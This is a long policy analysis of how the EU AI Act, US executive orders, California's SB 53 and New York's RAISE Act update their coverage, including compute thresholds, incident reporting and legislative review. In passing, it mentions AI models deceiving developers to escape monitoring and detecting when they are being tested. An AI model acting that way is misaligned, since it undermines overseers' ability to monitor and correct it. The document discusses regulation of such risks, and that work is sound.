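Suppose several electricity companies start using an AI system to decide which households behind on their bills to disconnect. The system predicts which households will pay fastest once their power is cut off. It doesn't estimate whether they can afford to pay, which might count as credit scoring and so already be on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

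The system probably meets the first condition. One of the eight areas is access to essential private and public services, and the Act's preamble mentions electricity as such a service. The uses already listed in that area include credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

For the second condition, Article 7 gives the Commission eleven criteria to consider, and several favor listing the system. A household can't opt out of the decision and has little power against its supplier. The article also doesn't allow the Commission to treat an elderly person's illness in an unheated home as easily reversible harm. Two criteria weigh against listing the system. It might bring benefits, such as finding homes that depend on medical equipment, and existing EU law may reduce the risk, since governments must already protect vulnerable customers from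 disconnection. The rest depend on facts the Commission would have to establish, such as how many suppliers use the system, what data it takes in, and whether an employee checks each recommendation.

The Commission then has to compare the result with uses already on the list, most obviously credit scoring. Bad credit scores affect far more people, but a disconnection can do worse harm to each person affected. Article 7 has no formula for weighing the two, so the Commission could defend either answer, and it claims "a certain margin of discretion" in applying the criteria. It also says that public concern is not enough and that the risk must be "demonstrable and comparable".

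That requirement can be hard to meet. One of the eleven criteria is whether a system has already caused harm, as shown, for example, by reports to national authorities. But the Act requires companies to report serious incidents only for systems that are already high-risk, so the company that sells the disconnection software would not have to report a death. The Commission would have to find the evidence elsewhere, perhaps from energy regulators, consumer groups or journalists. The Act's incident reports will therefore be more useful for deciding whether to keep or reword a listed use than for deciding whether to add a new one.

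If the Commission decided to add the system, it would consult the national experts and adopt a delegated act. If it did so in June, Parliament and the Council would have until September to object, or until December if either asked for more time. Suppliers would then have to meet the high-risk requirements, including risk management, human oversight and incident reporting, though the Commission would probably give them time to prepare.

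### Where the Act's evidence goes

The Act produces a good deal of evidence of its own. The table shows which of it the provisions on review mention.

| Evidence | Who receives it | Link to the review of the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems (Article 73) | National authorities, which notify the Commission | Article 66 lets the AI Board advise on them in the review; Article 7 counts reports of harm |
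| Reports of serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | The AI Office | None by name |
| Alerts from the scientific panel (Article 90) | The AI Office | None by name |
| The AI Office's own evaluations of models (Article 92) | The Commission | None by name |
| Monitoring of codes of practice for general-purpose models (Article 56) | The AI Office and the AI Board | None by name; the AI Office can encourage changes to the codes |
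| National reports on the use of banned practices (Article 74) | The Commission, every year | None by name, though the annual assessment covers the same subject |
| National reports on fines (Article 99) and on authorities' resources (Article 70) | The Commission | Article 112 requires the 2028 reports to cover both subjects |

The link between high-risk incident reports and the Commission's review depends on the AI Board, a committee with one representative from each member state. Under Article 66, the board "may" advise the Commission on the review, including on the incident reports. If it does, Article 112 requires the Commission to take the board's findings into account. If the board gives no advice, the Commission could complete its review without examining a single incident report. The Commission could still use the reports, since they count as "other relevant sources", but nobody could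 show that it had broken the law by leaving them out.

Article 112 is much more specific about how the system is run. The reports due in 2028 must cover how well staffed and funded the national authorities are, how much they have fined companies, which technical standards exist, and how many firms have entered the market. A reviewer could cover all four topics without finding out whether the Act had prevented any harm.

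The rules for general-purpose models produce the evidence closest to what the American disclosure laws collect, but that evidence has the weakest connection to the review under Article 112. A company whose model poses what the Act calls systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model, and require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. These are strong powers over a single model, much like the American highway agency's recall power. But Article 112 doesn't require the Commission to look for patterns across the alerts or to consider whether the rules for all models should change.

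The yearly assessment doesn't cover these rules either, because it is limited to banned practices and high-risk uses. The first report that must consider these rules as a whole is the general review due in August 2029, four years after they began to apply. Until then, the Commission can update some technical details by delegated act, and the AI Office can encourage revisions to the code of practice. The code can be revised within months to reflect new evidence, but companies choose whether to sign it.

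## Compute thresholds and the power to update them, 2023–2026

The AI Act's extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models depend mainly on one threshold, 10^25 training operations. California's SB 53 uses 10^26, the figure a US executive order introduced in 2023, and New York and Illinois have similar definitions. Developers add computing power so quickly that any such threshold goes out of date within a few years. The drafters knew this, so the order and the AI Act each gave an executive body the power to change the threshold, and California ordered yearly advice on whether to change it.

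### Why laws count operations

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Models trained with more compute generally perform better, so lawmakers use it as a rough guide to what a model might be able to do.

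Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. A developer can calculate it before training starts, but can test a model's capabilities only afterwards. Outsiders can check the figure against records of the chips. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold as a first filter to choose which models regulators examine, but not to decide which precautions a developer must take.

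*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), gives two methods for calculating training compute. Heim co-authored both this study and the other paper with the same main title. The study's formula for a language model is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more.

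Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds.

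The other method multiplies together the number of chips, their top speed, the training time and the share of top speed the developer achieved. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, would perform 3.5 × 10^26 operations in a hundred days at 40 percent of top speed, well above 10^26. Elon Musk's xAI had a cluster of that size by July 2024. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, a small error compared with how far the thresholds have drifted.

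### The American number, 2023–2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to report to the Commerce Department on "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety (Federal Register, 2023). Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

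The order also instructed Commerce to keep its definition current, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. A chart of the order's tasks by the law firm Brownstein lists a 90-day deadline for the reporting duty but none for the definition. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) noted that Commerce could use this discretion to cover more models.

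Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), a company would notify the department every quarter if it had trained a model above the compute threshold or planned to within six months. It would then have 30 days to answer questions about its security, who held the model's parameters, and the results of its safety tests. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or computing clusters.

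The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold. It changed the test for large computing clusters by raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in one data center. Commerce expected the number of companies covered to grow as the technology advanced, but noted that later updates to the thresholds might limit the increase.

The rule would have been a weak first step toward using disclosed evidence to revise regulation. Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that supply the military, so it presented the reports mostly as a way to learn whether the defense industry could get reliable models and what threats to prepare for. Companies' answers would have been confidential, so outside researchers and most legislators could not have used them to argue for a safety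 law.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, and the proposed rule never took effect. The threshold for models had lasted less than fifteen months and was never updated. The revocation followed an election and a promise to deregulate AI, and no finding from the survey appears to have played a part.

An order that Trump signed in June 2026 gave the Treasury and three other federal agencies until August 1 to define a "covered frontier model", according to TechTarget. Under the voluntary scheme, developers can check whether a model qualifies and give the government up to 30 days of early access to it.

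### The European number, 2023–2026

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI systems by use and had no category for models. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were negotiating, and they added separate rules for general-purpose models. When negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute in December 2023, probably only OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra had passed it. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticizes the Act's compute thresholds as a departure from its otherwise technology-neutral approach.

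According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, unless its developer can persuade the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions the number of users, scalability and access to tools as possible grounds for doing so.

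Article 51 also provides that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Parliament and the Council can object to these acts, as they can to changes in the high-risk list.

The Commission has spent two years preparing to use this power but has not yet used it. In its 2024 questions and answers, it said it might adjust the threshold or add others, and mentioned research under way at the JRC. The JRC published six outside studies in October 2025, including the one by Erben and colleagues. Erben and colleagues advised raising the threshold to 10^26 immediately and reviewing it twice a year. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced.

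The paper's forecast of how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP is very uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. The paper also acknowledges that its recommendation would probably have been different a year earlier. But the recommendation doesn't depend on the exact count, because even a few dozen thorough evaluations could overwhelm a small office.

France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold for another reason. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, that they wanted to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief national governments at an AI Board meeting on September 18.

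By February 2026 the Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to an internal note summarized in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It had moved work on the criteria for systemic risk to a list of lower priorities. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still had not committed to an update, though tens of models would exceed the threshold within months. The EU's July amendments to the AI Act did not change the threshold, which was still 10^25 in November 2026.

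The Commission is better equipped for this decision than most bodies that review a law. Developers must notify it of models above the threshold, and it can ask most others for their compute figures, which they have to keep on file. It can also consult the scientific panel, whose 60 experts advise on how to classify models (European Commission), and it can make the change itself. But Article 51 sets no date for an update. The Commission decides when one is "necessary", and it doesn't have to publish reasons for leaving the threshold alone or answer the JRC's advice. Sweden could point to a missed deadline when it won its case over the hormone-disrupting chemicals, but a government that sued over the compute threshold would have to prove that the Commission had misjudged the state of the art.

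### How fast a fixed number drifts

Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Erben and colleagues estimate that the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Developers bought many more chips, the chips improved, and training runs took longer. Meanwhile, better methods reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that this requirement had been halving about every eight months, close to a three-fold improvement a year.

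These trends push the threshold in opposite directions. The threshold has to rise by a factor of about five each year if a law is meant to cover the few largest models in the world, but fall by a factor of about three each year if it is meant to cover every model that can do a particular dangerous thing. The table applies both rules to California's threshold, starting on September 29, 2025, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

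| Date | Threshold that keeps pace with the largest models (×5 a year) | Threshold that keeps covering the same capability (÷3 a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| September 2026 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| September 2027 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| January 2028 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 8.4 × 10^24 |

California's Department of Technology owes its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, and must favor definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. If legislators adopt the recommendations that year, an ordinary bill would take effect on January 1, 2028. By then the largest training runs would be nearly 40 times bigger than at the signing, or 23 times if growth is four-fold a year. The two versions of the threshold would be about 450 times apart, so the legislature would have to decide the law's purpose before choosing a number.

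A delegated act is much faster. If the Commission took six months from draft to final act, the largest training runs would slightly more than double in size in the meantime. But by late November 2026 the Commission had not used this power, although the AI Act had been in force for almost two years and four months. That is slightly longer than California, which has no such power, will take from signing its law to making a first update.

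The JRC study's advice is also out of date. If training compute grows five-fold a year, raising a threshold tenfold makes up for about 17 months of growth. For the European threshold to have the same position relative to the largest models in December 2026 as it had in December 2023, it would have to be between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27. The proposed 10^26 would already be far too low for that.

These are projections from past averages, and recent models may not fit them. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their training compute, and there are no good outside estimates for those released in 2026. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which came out five months earlier. OpenAI seems to have focused more on further training a smaller model. If developers keep doing this, capabilities could rise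 while training compute stays flat. Erben and colleagues think that would make compute thresholds fail entirely, but they found no sign of it in their data through 2024.

The estimate for efficiency is also uncertain. Epoch puts the halving time at five to 14 months, so a capability that took 10^26 operations would need between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 two years later. That whole range is below California's threshold, and most of it is below or near the EU's. However, the researchers measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed to help someone build a weapon may fall faster or more slowly.

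### What counts toward the total

A fixed threshold also depends on the rule for what compute counts toward it. A smaller model can acquire much of a larger model's capability by training on data the larger one generates. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate that data from the smaller model's total, because an auditor could hardly tell which model had produced it. The Act's preamble, however, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that should count.

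Combined models pose a similar problem. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and joins them into one. Adding the totals gives 10^26, but Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest model's compute, because the combination mostly uses abilities the parts already had. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way, and would change the rule if anyone did. In this example, the two methods differ tenfold, which is also how much they recommend raising the threshold.

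Reasoning models weaken the measure in another way. They work through a problem in many steps before answering, so a user can get better results by using more compute on each question, and none of that compute is part of training.

### Ways to set the number

An automatic threshold would update without waiting for officials. Legislators could, for instance, set it at a tenth of the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues see several drawbacks. Companies could not plan around a threshold that changes whenever a competitor trains a bigger model. Leading developers might time or slant their announcements to influence it. A threshold tied to the largest run would also rise without accounting for improvements in efficiency.

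Scheduled reviews let officials consider all of this, but companies know the dates and can plan their training runs around them. The study therefore ultimately leans toward continuous assessment by a permanent expert office, even though its summary recommends two reviews a year. The two approaches could be combined, since a permanent office would understand the technology better than a committee that meets occasionally, and fixed review dates would let the public see when the office had delayed a decision.

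The study recommends lowering the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower one would catch many old and harmless models. It suggests using other rules for dangerous abilities that spread to cheaper models. Society may also adapt, for example when defenders use similar models to find and repair weaknesses in software. This argument is reasonable for cyberattacks but less convincing for biological weapons, since vaccines take far longer to make and distribute than software patches.

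### Alternatives to compute

Laws can use revenue instead of compute or alongside it. SB 53 already does so for its heavier duties, which apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Accountants check revenue every year, a company can easily tell whether it is covered, and the figure does not depend on how anyone trains a model. But revenue measures commercial success, and a well-funded developer with almost no revenue could still build a very capable model. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without selling a product.

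The policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that frontier AI laws should regulate developers rather than models, and choose them by how much they spend on AI research and development. Such a law would cover models that a company uses internally and never releases, and regulators would not have to decide whether each update makes a new model. They would have to define AI research spending, though, and a large company might meet the threshold by spending on AI for its advertising software. A small team that copies a dangerous capability cheaply would not be covered. The California report that Newsom commissioned expressed skepticism about tests that look only at a developer's general size. Among measures of cost, it favored compute, ideally combined with other measures.

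Capability tests come closest to measuring what the laws are about. The AI Act's legal standard is "high impact capabilities", and compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. But nobody can run the tests until at least part of the training is finished, so regulators would hear about a model later than they would under a compute threshold. Developers usually run the tests themselves, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asks for a capability-based option but concedes that benchmarks offer little legal certainty, because models soon reach the top scores and new tests replace the old ones. It supports compute for now as an imperfect indicator that companies already track.

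Another study in the JRC series proposes measuring systemic risk by reach, the number of people who use a model (CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*). A flaw in a model with a hundred million users can do widespread harm even if the model is not especially advanced, and a developer knows its user numbers. The Act already treats reach as one ground for designating a model. However, regulators would learn the number only after release, and a model that helped a single user make a pathogen would not stand out on this measure.

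Each measure misses models that another would catch, which is a reason to combine them. The Commission can do some of this without new legislation, since Article 51 lets it add benchmarks and indicators as well as change the compute threshold. It probably could not drop compute altogether, because the presumption is in the Act itself and Article 51 doesn't let the Commission remove it.

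## How California chose annual recommendations over rulemaking, 2024–2025

The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law. California legislators drafted a similar power for a state body in 2024 and again in 2025, but removed it from SB 53 shortly before the bill passed. The law Governor Newsom signed instead requires the Department of Technology to send recommendations to the Legislature each year, and the law's definitions change only if the Legislature passes a bill.

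### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The first, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have set up a Board of Frontier Models within the state's Government Operations Agency, and the state would have issued regulations each year to update which models the law covered. These updates would have determined which developers had to be able to shut down their models, hire independent auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

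The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis of Wiener's next bill, quotes much of the veto message. Newsom mainly objected to how SB 1047 measured risk. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He called adaptability "critical", wanted any framework to keep pace with the technology, and did not criticize the yearly updates.

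### The working group's advice

Newsom then commissioned the California report on frontier AI. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the working group that wrote it. The group published the final version in June 2025.

The report's "trust but verify" approach pairs disclosure with outside assessments because developers can disclose only what they know. The group also recommended protection for employees who report problems and an incident system that combines mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users.

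Like Heim and Koessler, the group thought compute thresholds might work best as a first filter, and it warned that any threshold must be easy to update "to avoid ossification". It didn't say which institution should update them. Its example, the EU's AI Act, supports giving that power to an agency, but the advice is general enough to fit other arrangements. Both supporters and opponents of SB 53 cited it.

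### The Attorney General's power

In July 2025 Wiener amended SB 53 to follow the report. The bill required the largest developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, but let them choose their own precautions. It defined a "large developer" as one that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General could change that definition by regulation, up to once a year. If he adopted no regulation, the original definition would stay in force.

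He could use this power only to cover well-resourced developers at the frontier. If he concluded that smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, he had to send the Legislature a report with a proposal and wait for a new law.

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Supporters led by the Secure AI Project argued that the Attorney General's power followed the working group's advice and that the limit on it protected small companies. Committee staff added that compute might not remain the best measure, in which case the Attorney General could have replaced it with a test based on capabilities or money.

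The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed the bill unless it was amended. They agreed that the law had to adapt, but they didn't want an official without expertise in AI to have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over which companies it covered, which they considered a major policy decision for the Legislature. They also noted that under the bill the Attorney General "may" adopt regulations each year, so he could just as easily examine the evidence every five years. They suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee might do more to keep the definition current, but did not recommend one. They also complained that the Attorney General could adjust the test for large companies but could not add a small company with a dangerous model.

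The trade groups were right about the drafting. Staff described the yearly update as a requirement, but the text left it up to the Attorney General. The groups' complaint about small companies is harder to reconcile with the rest of their letter. A law that could quickly reach a small developer would have to give an official more power to add companies, which the groups opposed.

### The September amendments

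At the July hearing, Wiener also accepted committee amendments that would have produced more evidence. Developers would have had to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The auditors would have checked whether each company followed its own protocol and sent a summary to the Attorney General, who would have included it in a yearly report to the Legislature.

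By September legislators had dropped both the audits and the Attorney General's power. They narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). The analysis doesn't identify who suggested the Department of Technology as the replacement. The trade groups had objected in writing to the Attorney General's power, so pressure from them is the most likely reason for the change. The amended text went into print less than a week before the September 11 hearing, and staff warned that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions.

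| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025, with committee amendments | SB 53 as signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who changes the coverage | A state agency, by regulation | The Attorney General, by regulation | The Legislature, by statute |
| What happens each year | The agency must issue an update | The Attorney General may issue an update | The Department of Technology must send recommendations |
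| Independent audits | Yes | From 2030 | None |
| Main duties | Take safety precautions, including a way to shut the model down | Publish detailed protocols and risk assessments | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| Highest penalty | 30% of the cost of training compute | $10 million | $1 million |

Anthropic, which develops frontier models, supported the amended bill and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The trade groups welcomed the changes but still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They thought it focused too much on developers' size and objected to the fines and to the confidential summaries that companies would have to send the state every three months.

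The final law settled the trade groups' point about drafting by requiring the Department of Technology to carry out its review every year, but the department can no longer make changes itself. The argument against delegating that power was weaker for SB 53 than for SB 1047. A company that an agency wrongly brought under SB 1047 would have faced audits and a possible ban on releasing its model. Under SB 53, it would mainly have faced publication and reporting requirements, and staff noted that many leading developers already published similar documents voluntarily.

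Moving the review from the Attorney General to the Department of Technology didn't obviously bring in more expertise. The department's main job is to approve and oversee the state's own computer projects. It is also part of the governor's administration, whereas voters elect the Attorney General separately.

### Three definitions and five factors

The final text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14* (2025), requires the Department of Technology to assess "recent evidence and developments" by January 1, 2027, and every year after. The department then recommends whether and how to update three definitions. A California Department of Technology page gives their current wording. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks.

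| Term | Current definition | What an updated definition should cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or other modification by the developer | Foundation models at the frontier of AI development |
| Frontier developer | A person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier |
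| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Well-resourced frontier developers |

The distinction between frontier developers and large frontier developers affects how much evidence the state receives. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but only large ones must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

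The department must take five factors into account:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. It must match any definition in federal law or regulation as far as the purposes of the California act allow.
2. Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether a developer can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover it.
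4. How simple it is to work out whether the law covers a person or model.
5. Whether people other than the developer can verify the answer.

Most of this list comes from the July draft, but the duty to match federal definitions is new. If Congress or a federal agency adopts a higher threshold, the department may have to recommend it for California.

Committee staff expected the department to be able to recommend definitions based on what models can do. The last three factors make that difficult, because capability tests come too late for a developer to know in advance whether the law will cover it. The department could still suggest filtering first by compute and then by capability tests, as the working group proposed.

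None of the five factors mentions the incident reports or risk assessments that SB 53 requires. The phrase "recent evidence and developments" is broad enough to include them, but the department could base all its recommendations on public comments and outside research alone.

### What counts as an incident

The September amendments also reduced what companies must report. Under the July draft, any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, was a critical safety incident. Under the final law, a theft counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A loss of control also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, whereas the July draft included property damage. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the developer must report it only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

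The July amendments would also have required a report the first time a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The state could have learned of a growing risk this way before anyone was hurt. The final law omits this requirement, so the incident reports will mostly concern harm that has already happened. NASA's aviation program, by contrast, also collects reports of near misses.

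### Who sees the evidence

Companies normally have 15 days to send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the section of the act published on Counsel Stack, the office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

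From January 1, 2027, legislators and the governor should receive two yearly summaries. The Office of Emergency Services will summarize the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General will summarize reports from employees who say that their company has broken the law or created a catastrophic danger. Both summaries must combine the information and remove names. They may not include anything that would endanger public safety or national security, or compromise a company's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Few companies train models this large, so a detailed account of an incident could easily identify the company involved, and the Office of Emergency Services may have to keep its summaries vague.

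The California Public Records Act generally lets anyone request government records, but the original incident reports, employee reports and summaries of risks from a company's internal use of its models are exempt. The July bill justified this kind of secrecy by the risk that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Those dangers are real, since an incident report might describe a flaw that others could exploit. But the exemption applies to the whole report, even if most of it is harmless, so journalists and researchers can't request a redacted copy.

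Legislators also have no automatic right to see the original incident and employee reports. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services "may" send them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. A legislative committee could try to subpoena a report, but it would first have to know that the report existed.

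The internal-use summaries are even harder to access. They cover models that a company uses itself, sometimes before the public knows they exist. The July draft would have made companies publish these assessments. Under the final law, large developers send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and the office must limit access to staff who need to know. Neither the provision on passing reports to legislators nor the one on the yearly report mentions these summaries. The state may therefore hold early evidence about the most advanced models without its lawmakers ever seeing it.

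The Department of Technology has no special access to this evidence. All three yearly reports have the same first deadline, so the department can't count on seeing the incident summary before it writes its recommendations. It gathered comments for the first report through a public form with instructions not to include confidential information.

California might stop receiving some incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, and that rule doesn't have to require reports to the state. This would spare companies from reporting twice, but it could leave the office with few reports to summarize.

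### What the review leaves out

The yearly review covers only some of the law's definitions. Nobody has to consider whether 15 days is the right deadline, whether the definition of an incident is too narrow, or whether companies should have to hire auditors after all. The July draft went slightly further by requiring the Attorney General to propose a way of dealing with smaller developers if he found that they posed a substantial catastrophic risk. That duty was removed along with his power to make rules.

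The Legislature doesn't have to hold a hearing on the recommendations, vote on them or explain why it ignored them. If it does nothing, the definitions stay the same even as frontier AI advances. *California's SB 53*, a guide from the policy research group Future of Privacy Forum, still counts the arrangement as a form of adaptability because it puts the question of updating the definitions before legislators each year.

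Even if legislators acted promptly, a law responding to an incident might not take effect for almost two years. If a company reported a serious incident in March 2027, the first yearly summary that could include it would be due in January 2028. A bill introduced that winter and passed by the end of the session would normally take effect in January 2029. The Office of Emergency Services could shorten the wait by sending legislators the company's report early, or legislators could pass an urgency bill by a two-thirds vote.

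### Reports that never arrive

California law already requires hundreds of agency reports like these, and many are apparently missing. CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit news organization, checked the register kept by the Office of Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's legal staff, and found that more than 70 percent of the 1,118 reports due in the year to February 2024 were missing. In December, it counted again and found that 84 percent of the 867 reports due since January were missing. Agencies had filed 138, but 68 of those were late, so about 8 percent arrived on time.

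These figures probably overstate the problem. Some agencies said they had finished their reports but not filed them properly, and the number of such cases is unknown. Reports must also go separately to each house of the Legislature, so a report missing from the register may still have reached legislators.

The clerks of the two houses record the reports they receive and may refer them to a committee. In the California State Assembly's *State and Local Agency Reports* (2025), for example, a December report on cigarette licensing fees goes to the budget committee and one on restoring a lake to the natural resources committee. Committees don't have to discuss the reports referred to them. Some legislators and their staff told CalMatters that they rarely use the register and instead rely on committees, the state auditor or direct requests to agencies.

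A report can come out too late to inform the decision it was meant for. In 2016 the Legislature exempted some farm vehicles from inspection and ordered the Highway Patrol to report on the effects by January 2022. The patrol finished its report in October 2021 but didn't release it until August 2022, one day after legislators voted to renew the exemption. Tom Lackey, the Assembly member who wrote both bills, said the findings could have changed the second bill. The renewal was also temporary, so he expected to revisit the issue a third time.

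Newsom's office says agencies can prioritize a report if legislative staff need it urgently for a decision. The Department of Technology's recommendations may benefit from this, since SB 53 is far better known than most laws that order a report. SB 53 also sets no end date for the duty to report, which is unusual. State law generally requires a bill that orders a report to end the duty after four years (Public.Law's *CA Gov't Code Section 10231.5*), and drafters add such a provision unless the bill's author tells them not to (FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*). The register entry, the California Office of Legislative Counsel's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives no end date and lists due dates up to 2039.

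A failed bill introduced in 2025 would have put more pressure on agencies to submit reports on time. It called for a yearly list of overdue reports, in which each agency would explain the delay and how it would avoid another (GovBuddy, *AB 733*). The Legislature could have withheld money from agencies that kept missing deadlines (LegiPlex 2025).

The Legislature usually doesn't adopt the recommendations it receives. CBS News' *They didn't just ignore audit warnings* examined a decade of recommendations from the State Auditor, who investigates how well state programs work. Legislators had not enacted about three in four of those addressed to them, leaving more than 300 outstanding. More than 60 bills based on audits died, some in committee without a public vote, and Newsom vetoed at least a dozen others. State agencies carried out at least three-quarters of the recommendations they received.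 The law requires agencies, but not legislators, to explain publicly why they haven't acted on a recommendation.

The duty to explain probably accounts for only part of this gap. An agency can often fix a procedure by itself, but changing the law takes majorities in two chambers and the governor's signature. Until 2022 the auditor also published a yearly list of recommendations that legislators had not enacted, with the committee responsible for each and what had happened to any related bill. The office stopped publishing it after a new auditor took over, saying it wanted to use its resources better.

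## New York, Illinois, Utah and Colorado, 2024–2026

In California, one agency receives incident reports under SB 53 and another recommends changes to the law's definitions. New York and Illinois copied most of the law, but each gave both jobs to a single office. Utah and Colorado passed their laws earlier, in 2024, to cover other uses of AI. Utah's act, which was due to expire after one year, set up an office to study AI and propose laws. Colorado passed much stricter duties, postponed them, and replaced them before any company had to comply.

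### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". In March 2026 New York replaced the whole text with one close to California's SB 53, and the new text takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states' requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports are identical.

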